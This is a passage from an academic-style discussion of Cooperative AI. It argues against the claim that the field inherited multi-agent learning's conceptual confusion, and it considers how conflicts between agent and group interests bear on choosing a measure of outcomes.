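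4. The agendas provide no general rule for such cases.
5. Cooperative AI took many of its games and methods from multi-agent learning, so it has inherited that field's confusion.

One can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth. The researchers whom Shoham and colleagues criticised had conflated describing, calculating and advising, and none of the five agendas covered whether an outcome was good for the players. Cooperative AI researchers do ask this, and the trouble over the field's main terms comes from asking it, so any confusion over those terms is different from the earlier one.

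In many games, an agent's interests conflict with its group's, and no definition will change that, so uncertainty about which measure is right may not be a confusion. Researchers can still say which measure a particular study uses. Stastny and colleagues said they would accept any of several measures, and their experiments produced clear results without settling which was right.
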